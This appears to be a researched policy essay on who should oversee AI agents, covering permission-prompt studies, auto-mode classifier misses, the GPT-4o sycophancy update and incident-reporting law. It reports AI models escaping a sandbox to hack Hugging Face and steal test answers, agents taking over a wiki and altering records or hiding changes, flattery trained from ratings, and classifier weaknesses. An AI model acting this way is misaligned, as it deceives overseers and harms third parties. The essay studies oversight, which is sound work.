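Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because it would be the right rate if 97% of the commands were safe. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, someone has to identify those commands and count how many of them users approve.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, which took place in a special test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews actions in Claude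 Code's "auto mode" and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
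| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the automated check would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with nearly 15% of those it caught. The 5% figure rests on only six refusals, but the results show no sign that people were especially good at spotting what the software overlooked.

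Testers also did worse later in sessions, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could destroy her own work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The results also omit how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, which matters because software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. When Anthropic measured this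 for an earlier version, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the result.

There is also some evidence from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has limits, because users choose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. I expect independent tests on people's own projects to narrow the gap between human reviewers and the check, but at 75 percentage points, the gap could shrink a lot and still be large.

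### Letting users write the rules

If people cannot keep up with individual prompts, they could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software, after publicly registering the main analyses. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including 11 necessary ones and 7 that went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

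One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and asked the participant about the other 10. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated check, then ask | User-written rules |
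|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection, although only their difference from approving each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons; their difference from the automated check did not. The main reason for the weak protection is that participants mostly used the rules to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", a reasonable choice because they could not have known that in advance.

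The automated check flagged all seven unrequested actions and sent them to the participants, but they approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action in plain language without recommending an answer, so a clear warning might have helped. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the check normally blocks a risky action itself, and the developer decides only if the agent asks her or is repeatedly blocked.

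Some approvals in this experiment were reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate even unasked. It is harder to explain why 35% of the people asked to approve each action, and 74% of those whose rules led to a prompt, let it read private messages. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended, though the result was similar among the original 94 participants. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

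### Fewer and larger decisions

Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions when asked to approve each action, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of the differences may help explain the gap. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, written in plain language and about things they understood, while the testers had to find one bad command in a long run of technical ones.

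Claude Code's usage data also suggests that people review larger decisions more closely. Before starting a big task, the agent can present a plan, and users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. A user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different approach. Still, a 39% rejection rate would be unlikely if users were approving plans without reading them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, likewise found that oversight began with setting up the agent and planning the work, before there was any command to approve.

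Users can also review more of an agent's work after it finishes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent works without stopping for approval of each command, and the user sees which files it changed, added or deleted at the end. Agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

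This would have made the "hello" example much easier, because the user would see the changed word instead of the code that changed it. But nobody can undo a password leak, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files. It also does not cover actions outside the file system, such as sending an email, and a long list of changes could become tiring to read. The approach works best where mistakes are reversible, as they often are in programming but less often in payments and messages.

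### Who checks the automated check

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it later became the built-in starting mode on every plan, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The vendor's own software has thus taken over approving the agent's actions, a task users were doing badly, with no public body involved.

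Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that the duty of overseeing agents falls almost entirely on users, who have to do their own work at the same time. Moving some of that duty to the developer eases this burden, but the developer then makes choices about risk that users used to make, however poorly.

One of those choices is how cautious the check should be. Anthropic describes a check with two stages, a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. In tests of an early version, the filter alone missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the review cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of bad actions missed to 17%. Over 10,000 ordinary actions, that is 40 needless interruptions instead of 850. Most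 users would probably accept more missed bad actions in return for fewer interruptions, though a hospital or a bank might not. The 17% comes from just 52 cases, so the true figure could be quite different.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested an early version with deliberately ambiguous requests. It let through most of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because it did not examine edits to files inside the project. Anthropic has since changed the software, and the test requests were much harder than everyday ones, but the test revealed a gap that Anthropic's headline figures had not shown. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when they affect important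 production systems.

Users may not know when software is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They chose the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot, but the agent still created an email draft without asking. They found no way to stop this without disabling the tool. Codex handled this better, because its automated reviewer was off by default and users could switch it on or off. The products were closed-source, so the researchers could see what the agents did but not how they decided.

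Anthropic meets a competent agency's requirements for expertise, access and the technical power to stop an action before it happens, but not for independence. The company writes the default rules, decides how many misses are acceptable and holds the records of what happened. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, because it promotes auto mode partly as a way to get more work done. Outside assessors have started to examine some developers' safeguards, but a user who wants to know how often the check failed last month still depends on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

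## Feedback buttons, complaints and incident reports

A user who notices that a chatbot or agent has done something wrong can still report it. One thumbs-down has almost no effect, but many thousands of clicks on feedback buttons can change how a model behaves. In April 2025, such clicks helped make ChatGPT worse.

### From a click to a model's training

Developers rarely publish how many conversations users rate, but the share seems to be small. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared two measures of satisfaction with Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own engineers. Software that judged the mood of users' messages could assess every conversation with more than one message, about 67% of the total. Far fewer conversations had a thumbs rating, even though the average user had 17 conversations to rate.

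Most of the ratings users submit are favourable. In samples of Claude ratings from October and November 2024, 75.7% and 73.4% were thumbs up, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which warns that the raters were self-selected and may have rated unusual conversations. Comments within conversations are more negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that negative comments were common in users' later messages and positive ones were rare. One likely reason is that people write again when an answer fails and leave when it works.

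Even the same person can give two different verdicts on the same chat. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people for a rating and questioned them about their experience. Many gave a perfect 5, but software that scored their interview answers produced a good number of 1s and 2s.

Ratings also reflect things other than the quality of the answer. In a small trial of a health-coaching chatbot, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found that replies arriving within 10 seconds averaged 4.25 out of 5, while those taking more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. For two of four types of user, the estimates suggested that always consulting outside tools would make the chatbot's answers objectively better but leave the users less satisfied.

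OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user ratings can influence training. The company gives a model a prompt, scores its responses with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. No user has seen these responses, so developers typically train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate them.

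Much then depends on how heavily each signal counts. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71, and training pushes the model towards flattery. (These numbers are invented, but OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind.)

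### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

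Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for a while but had not added a test for it to the release checks. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

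The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn them. Good ratings might show only that the training had worked.

Over the weekend OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

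User reaction misled OpenAI before the release and helped to expose the problem afterwards. The trial had reduced a small group's reactions to totals, none of which measured flattery. After the release, far more people used the model, and many described in words what bothered them. Someone who has watched ChatGPT praise her every idea for two days can explain the problem much better in writing than by clicking a button on one answer. In its account, OpenAI does not specify how much of the warning came from ratings and how much from written complaints.

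OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It handled every step of oversight itself, from detecting the fault to choosing the remedy, and its account mentions no regulator.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more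 willing to use it again.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports similar results on political topics. Its 3,285 participants preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them and tended to see the agreeable ones as unbiased. *Who's in Charge?* reports a similar pattern in real ratings from Claude users, who gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or take decisions out of their hands.

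ChatGPT's users complained about its flattery, so people's enjoyment of flattery has limits. Most of the experiments involved short conversations, and flattery may become more obvious and irritating with repetition. But a thumbs rating is also a reaction to one short exchange, so it probably shares the bias the experiments found, and someone whom a chatbot has talked into a bad decision may well press thumbs up.

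Reactions are safer as a clue to where faults lie than as a target for training. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to judge whether the chatbot had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have meant only some cells, and she lost all her data. In another, it polished a message pressing someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged this conversation only because the user sounded distressed. The target of a scam isn't in the conversation, so a search that starts from the user's mood will usually miss harm to other people. OpenAI's search also covers only users whose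 settings let the company use their data to improve its models.

### Complaints to a public body

Unlike a product rating, which stays with the company, a complaint to a public body creates a record that the company does not control. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), for example, takes complaints about products such as loans and credit reports and forwards each one to the company involved. The company generally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in harder cases. The CFPB then publishes the complaint in a searchable database without the person's name.

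A complaint database can reveal patterns that no single complainant could see. In January 2022 the CFPB reported that the share of complaints leading to any relief from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big US credit bureaus, had fallen from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021. A person who was refused relief knew only about her own case, in which the refusal might have been correct.

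Drug regulators have a more formal method for finding patterns in reports of suspected side effects, which doctors and patients usually submit without knowing whether the drug was the cause. Suppose 5% of all reports about a new drug mention liver injury, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested the method on British reports. They counted a drug and a reaction as a signal worth investigating if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. Of the 481 signals they found for 15 new drugs, 70% were already recognised side effects, 13% probably came from the patient's illness and 17% needed further investigation.

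The method works even though most side effects go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% went unreported. If doctors report one in twenty reactions of every kind, both percentages in the liver example stay the same, and so does their ratio. But uneven reporting distorts the ratio. For example, a frightening news story about one drug can prompt a burst of reports that makes it look more dangerous than it is.

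Consumer complaints have the same weaknesses. Keith Anderson, a former economist at the Federal Trade Commission, found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. His colleague Devesh Raval compared complaints with lists of known victims and found that people in heavily Black and Hispanic areas made up a smaller share of complainants than of victims. Complaints are also spread unevenly across subjects, with credit reporting accounting for more than four-fifths of the roughly 3.2 million that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received in 2024. An agency that set its priorities by complaint volume alone would neglect some of the people who most need help.

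A patient with a rash knows that something is wrong, but a person given confident, false advice by an AI may not. Complaints are therefore likely to reveal lost files and unwanted purchases much more reliably than flattery.

### What developers must report

In addition to taking reports from the public, regulators require companies to report some serious events. When an American drug manufacturer hears of a serious and unexpected side effect, it must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. Similar duties for AI are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose systems.

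California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report to the Office need only include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

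Members of the public can report through the same Cal OES portal, described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, meaning at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

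The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a form for these reports and does not treat them as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports doubts about how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test.

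### What companies have filed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

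A California official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't yet tell whether the state has received any.

In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September 2026 that it had not reported two other incidents, both from May. In one, its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, and, according to outside researchers, tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempt. In the other, its agents used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI may have judged that neither incident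 was serious enough to report.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face attack reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

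Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that change what governments know about a risk, even if nobody has been hurt. A company could send a short notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem. They also want authorities to have the power to investigate, since a brief summary leaves out how long the company took to notice the problem and whether it had missed earlier warnings. However, a wider duty could bury a small office in minor reports. California's emergency office has said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. One possible compromise, used in drug regulation, is to set a short deadline for serious and unexpected events and require periodic summaries of the rest.

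There is now some support for change. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November that include wider incident reporting, though the recommendations are not yet law.

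Public databases are of limited help. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that includes an entry on the attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The monitor draws on news coverage, so it cannot list an incident that nobody has made public.

The German wiki had received about 20 edits in a decade before roughly 17,000 posts appeared on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The evidence was public but became widely known only in September, when outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. If the wiki's owner had complained to California in May, the office could lawfully have left the complaint unread. Reports from individuals become useful to oversight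 when someone is obliged to collect, investigate and act on them.

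## When oversight has to move from users to an institution

Some failures of user control can be fixed while leaving the user in charge. For example, an undo function helps a developer who lets a bad command through because of approval fatigue. Better controls cannot fix other failures, because the user cannot tell that anything is wrong or because someone else suffers the harm. Economists studied both problems in trades such as car repair long before AI, and their work offers a reasonable way to decide which problems need an institution.

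### What a customer can judge

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before paying. Wine is an experience good, because she learns its quality by drinking it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

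Car repair is the standard example. A mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, but the owner never learns whether the old part would have lasted another five years. Because the same expert diagnoses the fault and does the repair, he can do too much work, do too little, or charge for work he never did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, analysed when markets deter such fraud. In theory, it can be enough that the seller is liable for failed repairs or that the customer can verify what work was done.

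The 2011 experiment tested this with 936 participants trading as buyers and sellers. Liability made a large difference to how well the market worked, while letting buyers verify the work or sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable.

An AI assistant combines all three kinds of good. A traveller booking a flight can check the date before she pays, and she learns whether she likes the assistant's writing by reading it. She may never learn whether its medical advice was sound, or whether the company really kept her chats out of training. Some problems emerge later, as when the tax office writes to her about a deduction the assistant invented. Since the same person can be able to oversee one feature but not another, it makes more sense to ask about particular harms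 than about whole products.

### Faults too rare for one person to see

Some faults are obvious when they happen but happen too seldom for any one person to meet. Suppose a fault occurs with probability p each time someone uses a system, independently of every other use. The chance of getting through n uses without seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

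n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Fault rate | Uses for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at ten uses a day | Cases a day among a million such users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years | 100 |

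If a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 uses, someone who uses the system ten times a day would need about 19 years to have a 50% chance of seeing it. After a year without seeing the fault, she can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1 in 1,200. A body that pools reports from a million such users has about 100 cases a day to learn from.

The agency does not need to hear about every case. If 94% went unreported, the median in the studies of drug side effects, it would still receive about six reports a day. Recognising those reports is harder. If one use in 10,000 led to a mistaken complaint, the same million users would also send in 1,000 mistaken complaints a day, and the agency could easily miss the six genuine reports without access to the underlying records.

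The formula also ignores the fact that real faults cluster. A speech system that fails on one regional accent may fail constantly for a few people and never for everyone else. Those few will notice, but they may blame their microphones, and only a comparison across users would show that they share an accent.

Anthropic's search of its own records gives an idea of the work involved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found relevant transcripts that the company had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The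 search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Because the company deliberately made the search broad, four in 481 million is not a meaningful fault rate.

Pooling therefore doesn't require a public agency, and the developer usually has the largest pool. But it also decides what to search for and whether to publish the result. In this case, preparing records for an outside assessor revealed the fourth incident.

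### Two incidents that no user could have stopped

User control is weaker still against third-party harm, because a user who notices a fault may have little reason to act if the harm falls on someone else. In two incidents in July 2026, the developers were running the models themselves, so no ordinary user was involved.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police first learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

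Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this type of case without naming the organisations involved, and describes the real-world impact as minimal. That seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, though luck played some part. A more convincing message might have wasted detectives' time, and they could not easily have known that it came from an AI company's test.

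The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was much more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified, and attributes it mainly to a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use. The Decoder reports that the intrusion involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

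Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI agent had broken in but not which model was behind it. OpenAI, meanwhile, had the records of its own test. An institution that received prompt reports from both companies could have matched them sooner, but only if both had known they had something to report.

Most victims are also less able than Hugging Face to detect an intrusion. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations affected by the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed anything until Anthropic told them. OpenAI has since notified dozens of outside parties about activity by its models (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). Outsiders have depended heavily on the developers for this information. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to set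 standards for when and how it shares such incidents, in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

### Suing afterwards or regulating in advance

People who suffer harm can sometimes sue, so third-party harm does not automatically call for an agency. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine which works better:

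- whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk
- whether the party that caused the harm could pay for all of it
- whether anyone would sue
- how much each system costs to run

Rules set in advance have an advantage over liability when the authority knows more than the company, when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Liability usually costs less to run, because courts deal only with harm that has occurred, while inspectors also have to check companies that would never have caused any.

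The threat of lawsuits can give a company too little reason to take precautions if victims often don't sue or the company can't pay full damages. Suppose a company could spend $30,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But if only one accident in five would lead to a lawsuit, the company expects to save only $10,000 in damages, so it skips the precaution. It would also skip it if victims always sued but it had only $2 million to pay them.

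A regulator could require the precaution, but the rule would also bind a company whose worst accident would cost $1 million. That company would spend $30,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm, and the regulator may not know enough to tell the two companies apart. Shavell (1984) analyzed this problem mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Regulation falls short because the authority lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Either approach can turn out better than the other, but using both is generally best. A legal minimum can then deal with the worst neglect, while the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more.

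For AI, two of the four conditions often favour regulation. One is that many people harmed by an AI system may never sue, either because they don't know that it harmed them or because terms of service like OpenAI's discourage them. The other is that no company could pay in full for a catastrophe.

A developer knows its own model far better than a government does. This is a good reason to keep liability, which leaves the developer to choose its precautions. It is also a reason to give an agency access to models and records, because the agency knows less partly because the law limits what it can see. The cost of running the agency depends on how many companies it has to watch. Few firms build frontier models, but a great many use AI to screen job applicants or answer customers, and inspecting all of those would be expensive.

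### Five questions

These ideas lead to a test that anyone can apply to a particular harm:

1. Can the user see it?
2. Can she judge how serious it is?
3. Can she avoid it at a reasonable cost? (American consumer law has a similar test of whether an injury was reasonably avoidable.)
4. Can she reverse it?
5. Is she the one who bears it?

If every answer is yes, the decision should stay with the user. A single no does not always mean that it should move to an institution, and the answers do not count equally. Who bears the harm matters most, because a skilled user can still harm a stranger whose interests she has no reason to protect. Reversibility comes next, since people can learn from mistakes they can undo, but someone has to act before a large, permanent harm happens.

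When users have trouble seeing or judging what an AI system does, they often need to share the work of oversight with an agency. A restaurant customer can't inspect the kitchen, so an inspector does that, and the customer still chooses where to eat. Opt-outs that an agency enforces work the same way, because the user still decides whether to opt out.

| Harm from | See it? | Judge it? | Avoid it? | Reverse it? | Bear it? | Oversight belongs mainly with |
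|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The user |
| Training data | No | Partly | Only for her own new chats | Hardly | Shared with others in the data | An institution, with the opt-out kept |
| An agent deleting files | Usually | Yes, for her own files | Partly | With a backup | Usually | The user, if she can undo it |
| Companion chatbots used by minors | Sometimes | Rarely | Hard for a child | Not always | Yes, but she is a child | An institution, alongside parents |
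| Biased hiring software | Only across many applicants | With enough data | Yes, by not using it | Rarely | No, applicants do | An institution |
| Dangerous capabilities of frontier models | No | No | No | No | Everyone does | An institution, before release |

The "tone" row covers settings such as brief or chatty, formal or relaxed, but not flattery that a developer has trained into a model. People tend to rate flattering answers highly even when those answers mislead them, so flattery is much more like a mechanic's unnecessary repair than a choice of style.

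Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists five sources of training data. A user's opt-in setting applies to only one of them, the chats of users who opted in. The other four are public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

Deleted files are an easier case, because the user usually knows what was in them and how much the loss matters to her, and she can restore them if she has a backup. The case is harder if the files belong to her employer's customers, or if the agent conceals what it did. Anthropic researchers have published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change. A user can't reverse a change she doesn't know about, so she would need a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

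Companion chatbots are designed to act as friends or partners. A lonely fourteen-year-old may enjoy one most when it is encouraging her to avoid everyone else, so her enjoyment is a poor measure of its quality. Her parents can judge better, but they are not in the conversation. An agency would also struggle to judge effects that take years to appear, but it could require companies to keep records, have researchers compare thousands of children, and change a default setting for all of them at once.

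In hiring, the user is the employer. It can learn a lot about the software and can stop using it, but the test still favours an institution because the applicants bear the harm. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, which might have been correct. Suppose the software passes 30% of applicants from one group and 24% of equally qualified applicants from another. An investigator would need records for about 850 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. No applicant has those records, and an employer that suspects a problem may prefer not to investigate.

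In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025) argue that decisions about jobs, housing and public benefits are a reason to stop relying on individual control. They say that individual rights cannot solve structural problems, and that giving people more controls can steer them towards what the designers want. They want lawmakers to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies and to ban the most dangerous systems. Their argument is persuasive for hiring software, where applicants have no control to exercise, but much less so for tone settings or an agent's access to someone's own files, where the user's choice can settle the matter.

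Individual users cannot oversee dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its Claude models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons development in certain computer-use tests. It considered the overall risk low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Someone using the same model to plan a holiday would see no sign of this, and refusing to use it would protect nobody. Only someone with specialist knowledge and access to the model can find such a problem before release.

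### The case for leaving decisions with users

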